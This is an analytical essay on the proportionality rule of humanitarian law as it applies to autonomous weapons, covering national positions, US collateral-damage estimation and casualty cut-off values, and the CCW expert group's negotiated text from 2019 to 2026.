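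The 2018 paper also proposed a narrow definition with five features, set out in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. Under this definition, the weapon carries a lethal payload, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once activated. It also kills regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets, and can learn and expand its functions by interacting with its surroundings.

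China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made these five features the criteria for an "unacceptable" weapon. An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* treats a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features. Such a ban would do little for proportionality. Few armies would want a weapon that attacks regardless of the target and cannot be switched off, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A developer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch or preventing the software from learning after launch, and the weapon might still be very bad at avoiding excessive harm.

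The conditions for an acceptable weapon are much stricter, at least on paper. If the radar-hunting munition uses a fixed target profile, does not learn, and loses its radio link to enemy jamming, it fits neither of China's two categories. It is not unacceptable because it lacks at least one of the five features, and it is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it. Many weapons that armies want for heavily jammed battlefields could also fit neither category.

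The categories also do not settle who must judge proportionality. China's conditions could allow machine assessment, a preset casualty threshold or operating limits, as long as people retain control and can suspend the weapon. The power to suspend is useful only if someone has enough information to recognise an excessive strike before it happens.

In its 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, China wrote of "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing IHL is adequate. As an example, it asked whether these weapons can discriminate and "make proportional decisions" on the battlefield. It thus discussed proportionality as an ability the machine might need, while Russia describes a duty of the people who use it. China does not choose between these views, though the choice affects whether the law has a gap. If only people carry the duty, a machine's inability to weigh lives leaves no gap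 in the law, because the commander must do the weighing or leave the weapon unused. If states intend machines to make the decision, existing law provides little guidance on how well they must do it.

China would consider a legal instrument banning unacceptable weapons, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, and would require measures to reduce the risks of acceptable ones. It opposes blanket bans because they could undermine legitimate defence. In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, China supported "continuous development of rules" within the treaty. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China's short statement does not mention proportionality.

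### India: building on what states have agreed

In 2024, India mentioned the proportionality rule only when endorsing conclusions the GGE reached in 2023, and gave no view of its own on how to judge proportionality. One of those conclusions, which the United States also cites, is that complying with the rule requires control over these weapons. The group also agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation.

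India attached particular importance to these conclusions, and in doing so accepted operating limits as one way to obey the law. But the conclusions do not establish that such limits are enough, and the words "when necessary" let each state decide when to set limits.

India relies on existing law mostly because of the consequences new rules could have. It told the UN Secretary-General that new technology could improve compliance with IHL, and that stigmatising the technology could harm developing countries, which have much to gain from its civilian uses. It also wanted states to recognise their "differing security realities" and avoid parallel sets of rules.

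India's point about security has some basis in the proportionality rule, because the same target can have more military value in one conflict than in another. But a commander's security situation does not change how many people live beside the radar. India's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid fixed casualty figures for every country than to oppose a minimum standard for what commanders must find out about civilians.

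At the September meeting, India called the elements that the GGE had just agreed on "a strong and carefully balanced foundation". It wanted the group to keep deliberating and to give states a place to discuss how they apply those elements at home.

### Leaving the method to each state

Relying on existing law leaves each government to decide how its commanders judge proportionality. Austria warned at the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which it thought could undermine international law.

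Two armies could send identical munitions over the same twenty-kilometre strip, one requiring drone footage from the past half hour and the other relying on a week-old map, and both could say that their commanders judged the expected harm acceptable. If the second army could easily have obtained newer information, it failed to take a feasible precaution, and existing law covers that failure. The law gives much less guidance on choosing between footage that is thirty minutes old and footage that is two hours old. Outsiders may also never learn which an army used. As Russia points out, Additional Protocol I does not require states to publish their legal reviews of new weapons.

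These states can fairly reply that the law has never prescribed a method for artillery or aircraft either. Israel's distinction between binding rules and other concepts supports this reply, since a government that leaves the method open must still achieve the result the rule requires. Russia also objects to international standards of "responsible" military AI. In its June 2026 paper, it called them subjective, asked who would decide whether a state had met them, and accused a group of countries of trying to impose standards that serve their own interests.

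Russia's own approach has the same problem, because each government that chooses its form of control also decides whether that choice is good enough. Yet Russia wrote in the June paper that states need a "unified and clear understanding" of how to implement the law in practice to meet their obligations. Perhaps it wants states to agree on what the law means but remain free to choose how they comply. With autonomous weapons, these are difficult to separate, because the area, the flight time and the ability to intervene largely determine whether a commander can foresee the harm.

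In September Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of control. Russia and India both favour exchanging national practices, which could at least reveal where armies differ. But Russia insists that such exchanges be voluntary and respect national security and commercial secrecy. To assess a munition's use, outsiders would most need facts such as its search area, flight time and error rate, which are also among the facts an army has most reason to keep secret.

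## Expert studies of casualty thresholds and operating limits

Armies keep most details of their targeting secret, but one version of the American method for estimating civilian harm is public. Two military lawyers have proposed building something like it into autonomous weapons, along with a preset numerical limit on expected harm.

### How US forces estimate civilian harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. At each of the first four, an analyst looks up the weapon's radius in a table and draws a circle of that size around the aim point. If the circle contains no civilians or civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst usually moves up a level, where the circle is smaller because the rules allow fewer weapons and fewer ways of using them. At level 4,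 for example, a guided bomb must normally explode inside the target building or underground, so the walls or soil absorb the fragments.

A "low" estimate still allows some risk. For the first three levels, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, planners accept slight blast damage to nearby buildings and assume that civilians are indoors.

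The analyst estimates the number of civilian casualties only at level 5, using figures for how densely people occupy each type of building. Better intelligence about a particular place can replace these figures.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the estimates are "perishable". The estimates are also based on the weapon working as designed, and exclude secondary explosions and passers-by whose presence nobody can predict. According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. Even a munition that perfectly estimated the harm around radars could therefore kill many civilians by mistaking a bus for a radar.

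The method has a variation for moving targets that would suit a loitering munition. The analyst may draw a circle around each civilian object near the target's possible route, instead of around the target. The estimate is low if the analyst is reasonably confident that the target will be outside all the circles when the weapon explodes. A commander who doesn't know where a radar is may still know where the houses are, and could load the same circles into a munition as no-strike zones. These zones would be an operating limit, because the munition would only have to check the radar's position against a map.

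### A figure that decides who must approve

In the 2015 version, the analyst compared the casualty estimate with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" (NCV). The president, the secretary of defense or a senior commander set this value for each operation. If the estimate exceeded the NCV, the strike needed approval from higher up the chain of command.

The cut-off value did not settle whether the harm was excessive compared with the expected military advantage. That was a separate question, the last of the method's five basic ones, which also covered whether the decision had to go to a higher command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also noted that the limits might reflect policy, such as the sensitivities of foreign partners, and asked readers not to treat the method as evidence of customary law. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre similarly called damage estimates a decision-support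 tool "rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014).

Defense Daily, a trade publication, traces the cut-off values to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. An armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar with four other people. A military lawyer refused permission to fire because nobody could prove that the four were bodyguards, and Omar drove away. According to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the drone cell, commanders later agreed on figures in advance, largely so that lawyers could not reopen the argument during an operation.

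The casualty limit was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Gersten said that the limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. The limits thus included a rough judgement of what each kind of target was worth.

Gersten also described asking for permission to exceed the value during the war against the Islamic State group. He sometimes needed authority for 14 or 15 casualties and called General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, in the middle of the night. Gersten said Austin agreed every time and told him to do what he thought best. Austin may have had good reason to trust an experienced officer's judgement, but a referral that is always approved does little except delay the decision.

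### Why the Pentagon dropped the cut-off values

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because it found them neither effective nor useful. The version of the instruction that eliminated them is classified. US forces continued to estimate collateral damage, using software that automates part of the work.

Critics disagreed about the change. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off is lower. This is plausible, but an army that sets a low cut-off probably takes other precautions too, and these may explain part of the benefit. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives the enemy time to commit atrocities. His objection is specifically to zero, so a higher cut-off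 would meet it.

More basically, a cut-off is only as good as the estimate an analyst compares with it. Marc Garlasco, who helped select targets in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that planners had used old census figures and that the military did not check predicted deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon said it is generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimating tool because so many things contribute to civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who worked on a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, strongly disagreed and said the military needed such statistics because predictions and outcomes differed. The Pentagon has a fair point about whether a tool saves lives overall, but that doesn't explain why investigators could not compare predicted and actual deaths for a sample of strikes.

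On 17 March 2017, US forces in Mosul dropped a guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State group had placed there, and more than 100 civilians died. The commander who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would not have approved the strike if he had known. A casualty cut-off of 5, or even 50, cannot stop such a strike if nobody has counted the people in the building, and the standard method for estimating collateral damage leaves out secondary explosions.

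US practice has changed again since then. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, March 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. In May, the Department of War Inspector General (2026) warned that the department might not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Parts of the department had stopped funding the data platform for this work and lost or reassigned many staff. These cuts will probably make it harder to learn whether the estimates are accurate.

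### Building a threshold into a weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, argued that an autonomous weapon could use a threshold lawfully. They had no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to estimate civilian harm much as American analysts do, because the analysis relies on objective data and algorithms. They accepted that this would cover only half of the comparison, which also requires judging the military advantage. Because military advantage depends so much on context, they doubted that machines would soon be able to assess it robustly on their own.

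They proposed that people do the weighing beforehand. A person would decide how much expected civilian harm destroying a tank generally justifies, and the weapon would not fire if the expected harm exceeded that limit. Because the value of a tank varies, the limit would have to be either "very conservative" or adjustable. They thought a limit of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the conflict, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed limit.

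An adjustable limit would give commanders more flexibility, because they could set it just before launch or change it by radio while the weapon was searching. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected weapons that could adjust the limit themselves. For example, a weapon might raise the limit on civilian harm if it found a concentration of tanks, or a tank heading towards the front.

In their view, people would still make the proportionality decision by launching the weapon into a particular area, programming it, or revising its instructions, and would remain fully responsible for obeying the rule. An officer who sent an imprecise weapon into a city, where excessive harm was reasonably likely, would break the rule whatever the weapon's software calculated.

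Human Rights Watch had argued that proportionality takes more than balancing quantitative data, and that no one could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes behind human judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that the law should not hold machines to a higher standard than people. Soldiers in combat also face confusing, unforeseen events, and the law requires only that they act reasonably.

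They supported this with cases in which people had misread good information. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because its crew believed the plane was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The case is a good reason not to assume that people will always do better than machines. But the crew was wrong about what the aircraft was and where it was heading, which are matters of fact, and no similar fact settles how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a tank.

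### What a fixed limit misses

A very conservative casualty limit resolves much of the concern about close cases. If nearly every reasonable commander would accept one civilian death to destroy a tank in a major battle, a weapon held to that limit avoids most disputed cases. The limit will sometimes rule out a lawful strike, but the proportionality rule never requires an army to attack.

The limit is less reassuring when a weapon strikes many times. Suppose the limit allows up to one expected civilian death per tank, and a group of such weapons destroys 30 tanks in an afternoon. Each strike stays within the limit, but the operation could be expected to kill as many as 30 civilians. Whether that is excessive depends partly on the military value of the thirtieth tank after the other 29 had been destroyed. A cap on total expected civilian deaths would help, as would having a person review the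 limit between strikes.

Letting the weapon adjust its own limit can also shift the weighing from a person to the software. A person who specifies a limit of 1 for a single tank and 2 for a group of ten or more has done the weighing for both cases. But if the software works out for itself how much a concentration of tanks matters, it is judging military advantage, which is machine assessment. Schmitt and Thurnher described a weapon that would account for "specified variables", which suggests that they mainly had adjustments set by a person in mind.

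In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) took a more favourable view of machine assessment in principle, arguing that targeting decisions do not involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. He had seen many violations by people in armed conflicts and none by robots, and he hoped that machines might respect the law better. A robot feels no hatred or fear and can wait until the last moment before using force.

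But Sassòli also concluded that a weapon would need constant updates on military advantage to apply the proportionality rule. If headquarters cancelled the air raid that a radar strike was meant to support, for example, someone would have to tell the munition to lower its limit. A munition designed to work when the enemy is jamming its radio link cannot count on such updates. It would have to use the conservative limit, fly for only a short time, or stop attacking when the link failed.

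### Israel's orders of October 2023

Reports about the war in Gaza give some evidence of what can happen when an army sets casualty limits in advance for a large class of targets. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported on an order that Israel's military leadership issued on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. According to the newspaper, officers in earlier Gaza wars could sometimes risk up to five civilians and only rarely ten or more. It also reported a limit of 500 civilians a day, which the military removed two days after imposing it.

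The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October, but told the newspaper that its forces had consistently used means and methods that complied with the law. An order of this kind sets how much risk an officer may approve without asking a superior. The officer must still decide whether a particular strike is proportionate, so the order does not by itself prove that the forces broke the law.

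Even so, the reported limit is hard to call conservative. Killing one low-ranking fighter usually has little military value, so an officer who treated 20 as the permitted number would probably approve many excessive strikes. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, had already concluded from a strike on Jabalia that Israel tolerated several times as many civilian casualties as the United States had in its war against the Islamic State group. One strike is weak evidence of a general policy, but the later report is consistent with that conclusion.

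These reports are relevant to the proposal to give autonomous weapons a preset casualty limit, although they don't show how such weapons behave, because people approved the strikes. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument depends on someone choosing a cautious limit, and whoever chooses it may be under great pressure after an attack on their own country. If the limit were in software, one order could raise it in every weapon at once. The weapons would then apply the new limit even where an officer who thought it too high might have refused to approve the strike.

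### A threshold for the four radars

A casualty threshold would reduce expected deaths in the earlier example, in which a weapon strikes four radars that each have a 5 per cent chance of standing beside housing. Suppose the weapon holds fire when its estimate exceeds 5 deaths, but its sensors fail to detect the residents 20 per cent of the time. It still strikes isolated radars, which contribute 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 expected deaths per radar. It strikes a radar beside housing only when its sensors fail to detect the residents, which adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 12 = 0.12. Expected deaths for all four radars are 4 × (0.095 + 0.12) = 0.86, compared with 2.78 without the threshold.

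Any threshold between 0.1 and 12 would give the same result as 5, because in the example the weapon's sensors detect either all the residents or none of them. The improvement comes from the sensors. If they missed the residents half the time, perhaps because people were asleep indoors, expected deaths would rise to 1.58. The threshold would matter if the sensors detected only some of the residents. If the weapon's estimate were 4 deaths instead of 12, it would fire with a threshold of 5 but not with a threshold of 2, which is a good reason to set the threshold low.

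The figure of 0.86 leaves out military advantage, so it cannot show whether the operation is proportionate. It also leaves out damage to civilian objects, indirect harm such as a lost water supply, and strikes on vehicles that the weapon mistakes for radars. It assumes that the enemy does not react. If the enemy moved all four radars beside housing, the weapon would hold fire most of the time, but it would still destroy 0.8 radars and kill 9.6 people on average. That is 12 deaths per radar destroyed, the same ratio as without a threshold.

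Under the ICRC's test, the commander would still have to judge the possible strike beside the housing. The commander would also have to consider ways to reduce the 20 per cent failure rate. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves argued that an army may not rely on an autonomous weapon alone if another feasible means of identifying the target would measurably help. Their example was an uncrewed aircraft that first narrows down the enemy's location. The same reasoning would apply to an aircraft that looked for residents.

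### What expert groups say about operating limits

Participants in the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting on proportionality discussed estimation tools as aids to a commander's decision. Studies of autonomous weapons have focused more on the conditions under which people can make that decision in advance.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues recommended combining three kinds of control: limits on the weapon itself, such as its target types, area and duration of use; control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out; and supervision by a person who can intervene.

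Combining the controls makes sense because each covers a weakness in another. A two-hour limit on the radar-hunting munition does not stop families from returning after an hour, but a roadblock might, and someone watching a video feed could call off the strike if the roadblock failed. A casualty threshold could be a further safeguard, but it would matter most when the other controls had failed, so a commander should not use it as a reason to relax them.

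Armies already combine such controls. According to the ICRC, many autonomous weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But it also sees armies loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they use them against. If that continues, the good record of older systems will be weaker evidence of how newer ones will perform, because the older systems rarely operated near civilians.

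Some lawyers who oppose a ban also support operating limits. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that a weapon unable to tell civilians from combatants could still be lawful in a remote desert or on the high seas, provided its users could confine it to such an area through its range and endurance or through programming. They thought a time limit was arguably necessary too, since few places are always empty of civilians. They and the ICRC therefore agree on much of what a careful commander would do, but disagree about whether states need a new treaty to require it.

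In 2019, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers from several countries, divided human control into control by design and control in use. Control by design means that engineers build a weapon people can understand and stop, and control in use means that soldiers learn enough about the situation and act on it. In reports from 2021 and 2023, SIPRI found that existing law already limits autonomous weapons, but that states still needed to clarify what it requires of the people who use them.

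The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to make that discussion more concrete. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes 43 scenarios that UNIDIR published in July 2026. They cover fighting on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. Each comes with legal questions that UNIDIR deliberately leaves unanswered. Governments can work through a scenario with their own lawyers and officers, then compare their reasoning with other governments' without revealing how their weapons perform.

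UNIDIR scheduled four workshops based on the scenarios for the GGE's session in Geneva between 31 August and 3 September 2026, according to UNODA (2026). Such exercises could show where military lawyers from different countries agree, which would help both diplomacy and software testing, but they cannot measure how often a sensor misses the people in a house. If lawyers from 20 countries independently judged the same strike excessive, engineers would have at least one case with an accepted answer. A weapon's software could not settle a case on which the lawyers split evenly, and a cautious commander would not use the weapon in that situation.

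## The common text negotiated in Geneva, 2019 to 2026

The governments in Geneva worked on what people must be able to judge and control when they use an autonomous weapon. They never tried to agree on how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. In September 2026 they reached consensus on wording that the United States praised and the ICRC considered a sufficient basis for a treaty.

### What states agreed in 2019

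In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up, as Digital Watch records. Under these eleven principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles do not mention proportionality. One principle, which the group added in 2019, allows "human-machine interaction" to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. This wording suits both governments that set limits before launch and those that want an operator to watch each strike.

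The group was more specific in its report for that year, concluding that human judgement is essential to ensuring that any use of these weapons complies with international law. It added that complying with proportionality and related rules requires people to make "certain judgements" in good faith, using the information available to them "at the time". The group did not specify which judgements, or whether "the time" meant activation or the strike. These could be two hours apart for the loitering munition that searches a strip of land for a radar.

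In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning provisions that a future treaty or political declaration might contain. They did not decide which it would be. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the first draft of what diplomats called the rolling text during the group's second session of 2024, and kept revising it.

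### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) was provisional, because delegations would treat nothing as agreed until they had agreed on everything. It names proportionality twice, each time in a list with distinction and precautions, and gives no guidance on comparing civilian harm with military advantage. But several clauses affect who makes the comparison and how much that person knows.

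The definition covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person "sets the parameters of the target(s)", so the radar-hunting munition is covered even though a commander has chosen the type of radar. Choosing the target type would not exempt a government's weapon from the rules, but the government could use operating limits to comply with them.

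The text prohibits using an autonomous weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks "as required by IHL" in the particular situation. This is the draft's most important prohibition for proportionality, because a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot estimate the harm to be weighed. It applies to particular uses, so it might prohibit using a munition over a town but not over an empty valley. But the phrase "as required by IHL" leaves existing law to determine how much a commander must foresee, and states disagree about what that law requires.

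Another clause calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly of the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Software whose assessment replaces a person's is hard to reconcile with this clause. The clause leaves room for software that estimates casualties for a commander, and for a munition that holds fire when it detects people, since the commander can take both into account. However, it belongs to a non-exhaustive list of measures that states "should" take, so a government could argue that it had ensured human judgement in some other way.

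The same list recommends limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon "can undertake autonomously". The text sets no figures. A limit on the number of autonomous engagements makes sense only if the weapon may carry out some without a person's approval, so the text cannot require a person to approve each strike.

States should also ensure that the weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the operation. This protects the judgement a commander made at launch. Suppose the munition finds no radar in its twenty-kilometre strip and extends the search by one kilometre. The strip grows by only 5 per cent, but if the extra kilometre contains the valley's only village, the commander has not considered most of the people at risk. A sensible test would therefore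 measure the effect on civilians rather than the distance.

The text does not mention casualty thresholds, but a threshold could count as a mission parameter. If so, a weapon that determined automatically when to accept more civilian deaths would probably breach the clause, while one that followed a rule written by a person, such as a higher limit for a group of ten tanks, probably would not.

Other provisions would help commanders get the information they need. States should test the weapons in realistic simulations, train their users and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law. Investigators could then compare the harm a commander had expected with the harm that occurred.

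### The drafts of June and July 2026

The chair issued another rolling text on 5 June and circulated a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA's list of documents. The chair's new definition, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), differs slightly from the December version. It covers weapons that can select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operating the system", and drops the phrase "in the execution of these tasks" after "intervention". Without that phrase, a government might argue that an operator who set the limits had already intervened. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition, a reading that would defeat that argument.

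The July draft was stricter than December's about mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty's statement to the GGE on 1 September, described the July draft as assuring that only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters. December's clause had barred only significant changes. The July draft kept the limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements, but dropped the December clause restricting these weapons to military objects. The ICRC wanted that clause restored.

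By the summer, the draft also required these weapons to be reliable, predictable, traceable and explainable. Brazil later said that reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version of the rolling text. The December version includes none of the three and requires only that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

Predictability is the most important of these qualities when a commander judges proportionality before an attack. Traceability matters more afterwards. The University of Nottingham's delegate defined it as recording and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Investigators could use those records to check whether a munition had detected the people in a house before it struck the radar outside.

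### The last week of bargaining

On 3 September, with two days left, the chair circulated a revised draft. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, he said he had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Germany, Austria and others regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

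The chair had also made a smaller change that could have mattered more for proportionality, adding "as feasible" to a paragraph on exercising human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Sri Lanka objected that this could turn "an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference". Stop Killer Robots worried that states could treat the measures for human control as a list of options.

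The objection is sound for proportionality. In the rule on precautions, "feasible" means that an attacker need not do the impossible. The ban on excessive attacks has no such exception. If a commander cannot feasibly find out who lives near the radars, the duty to take precautions may require nothing more, but that does not make an excessive attack lawful. A commander who cannot form a reasonable expectation of the harm should hold off.

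Delegations also disagreed about the wording of the draft's three prohibitions. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", and called the change stylistic. India sympathised. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru wanted to keep the word "prohibited" because they favoured an instrument that bans some weapons and regulates the rest. Norway conceded that the two versions impose more or less the same duty.

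The United States had technical concerns about the second and third prohibitions, and thought that other paragraphs already covered their subject. In the December version, the second prohibition banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The point about overlap has some force, since another paragraph already required every use to comply with IHL. Still, a separate ban would make it clear to commanders that they may not use a weapon at all unless they can foresee its effects. The United States had co-sponsored the 2023 draft articles, which contained a similar condition on developing these weapons, so it probably objected to the form of the rule more than to the idea.

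States disagreed less about whether proportionality applies to new weapons. Russia wanted the text to affirm that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States replied that some rules, such as those on mines, do depend on the technology, but accepted that the rules on attacks, which include proportionality, do not.

States found it harder to agree on reviews of modified weapons. The draft called for a new legal review after significant changes to an existing system. Russia wanted to delete this provision, and the United States could not accept it. A software update could make a munition more likely to classify a lorry as a radar. Without a new review, the commander might still rely on the old error rate to estimate civilian harm.

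### What the final report kept and lost

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of 5 September. The report is officially dated 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached consensus. Consensus meant that no party objected, although several had complaints.

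The chair summarised the result at a meeting the following week. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", with measures for exercising them. It also requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Brazil, Norway, France and the ICRC listed what had been removed from the report, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

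| Subject | December 2025 | Summer 2026 drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" by early September | "Control and human judgment" |
| Unpredictable effects | Ban on use | Broad support for a ban, according to the ICRC | No ban |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Only a person may change them | No requirement for human authorisation |
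| Reliability, predictability and traceability | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Ethical considerations | People should give them due regard | Included in July | Not mentioned |

Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, and that the final version also removed references to design and development. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

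Disagreement over terminology helps explain some of the cuts. The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard terms such as "predictable" as agreed terms in IHL, or think that states interpreted them the same way. In an earlier discussion, also recorded in a United Nations transcript, one delegation said the difficulty was using words with separate technical meanings. It wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That would have been a useful standard because it ties predictability to what the commander has to decide. The requirement that people can understand the weapon's anticipated effects preserves part of this standard.

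Dropping the rule on mission parameters is harder to defend. Operating limits can replace a human judgement about each strike only if the weapon keeps to them. France listed limits on a system's power to modify its own mission parameters among the subjects that still needed work. Norway said that the requirement for human authorisation had not matured in time. A state could still require such authorisation in its own rules, and a commander would have trouble estimating the harm from a munition that might redraw its own search area, but the agreed text no longer states the requirement.

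States also clarified which weapons they meant. Before the adoption, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function, as another United Nations transcript shows. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class is still covered, but it may not be if people have chosen the specific target or group of targets themselves.

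During the talks on this paragraph, one delegation objected to adding a reference to "the moment of engagement". In remarks recorded by the United Nations, it argued that the human has already made the critical judgement after determining the specific target. That is largely true for distinction, but proportionality also depends on when the attack happens. A school beside a radar may be empty at night and full by morning, so a person who picks the radar but leaves the timing to the weapon has not settled how much civilian harm to expect.

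### Each strike, or the use of the weapon?

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" helped bring the two camps together because it does not specify what a person must judge. It does not require someone to approve each strike, but it leaves open whether a person must judge every strike that might happen, as the ICRC holds, or may judge the risk from using the weapon as a whole, as the United States proposes.

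The December text supports both readings because it requires that the "use and effects" of the weapon comply with the law. The United States could stress "use" and the ICRC "effects". In the example of four radars, the text does not specify whether the commander should assess the strikes together or separately.

"Context-appropriate" adds flexibility but, like the American "appropriate levels", sets no minimum. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, more than a year after the group began drafting.

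By September 2026 the text referred to "control and human judgment", an order in which "human" no longer describes "control". This suited the United States, which had refused to accept "human control" in March and has argued that software can help control a weapon's effects. Docherty wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but said it could support the new one because the text clarified that humans exercise the control.

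Delegations then gave their own readings of the text. Italy said that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", wording that easily covers limits set before launch. Turkey said it understood that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase. It also maintained that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised. The ICRC welcomed the affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force, but regretted that states had not turned this into specific guidance for the weapons' developers and users.

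The ICRC's criticism is fair. The agreed principle requires a human to exercise judgement but does not specify how recent the information about the villages must be when an officer prepares to launch the munition. Norway said the report lists only some of the measures for keeping human control. Delegates' statements do not make clear whether the detailed limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes survived.

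The agreement requires human judgement at some point, so a state that accepts it could not easily maintain, as the British defence ministry did in 2011, that an attack is lawful simply because the weapon's software assessed proportionality properly. The states have not agreed on how much of the eventual strike that judgement must cover.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for turning the elements into a treaty grew during the last year of the talks. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The figure reached 76 in early September, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, or about 55 per cent. At the midpoint of the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on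 autonomous weapons* reported a higher figure. The counts are not strictly comparable, since a state may be willing to negotiate without insisting on a binding result.

At the preparatory meeting in September, the parties had set out what they wanted from the conference. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, among others, wanted a mandate to negotiate. Norway and Switzerland favoured a binding instrument but were open to combining it with non-binding measures. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate and was ready to look for another mandate that everyone could support. Russia wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. Turkey had said before the report's adoption that the work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

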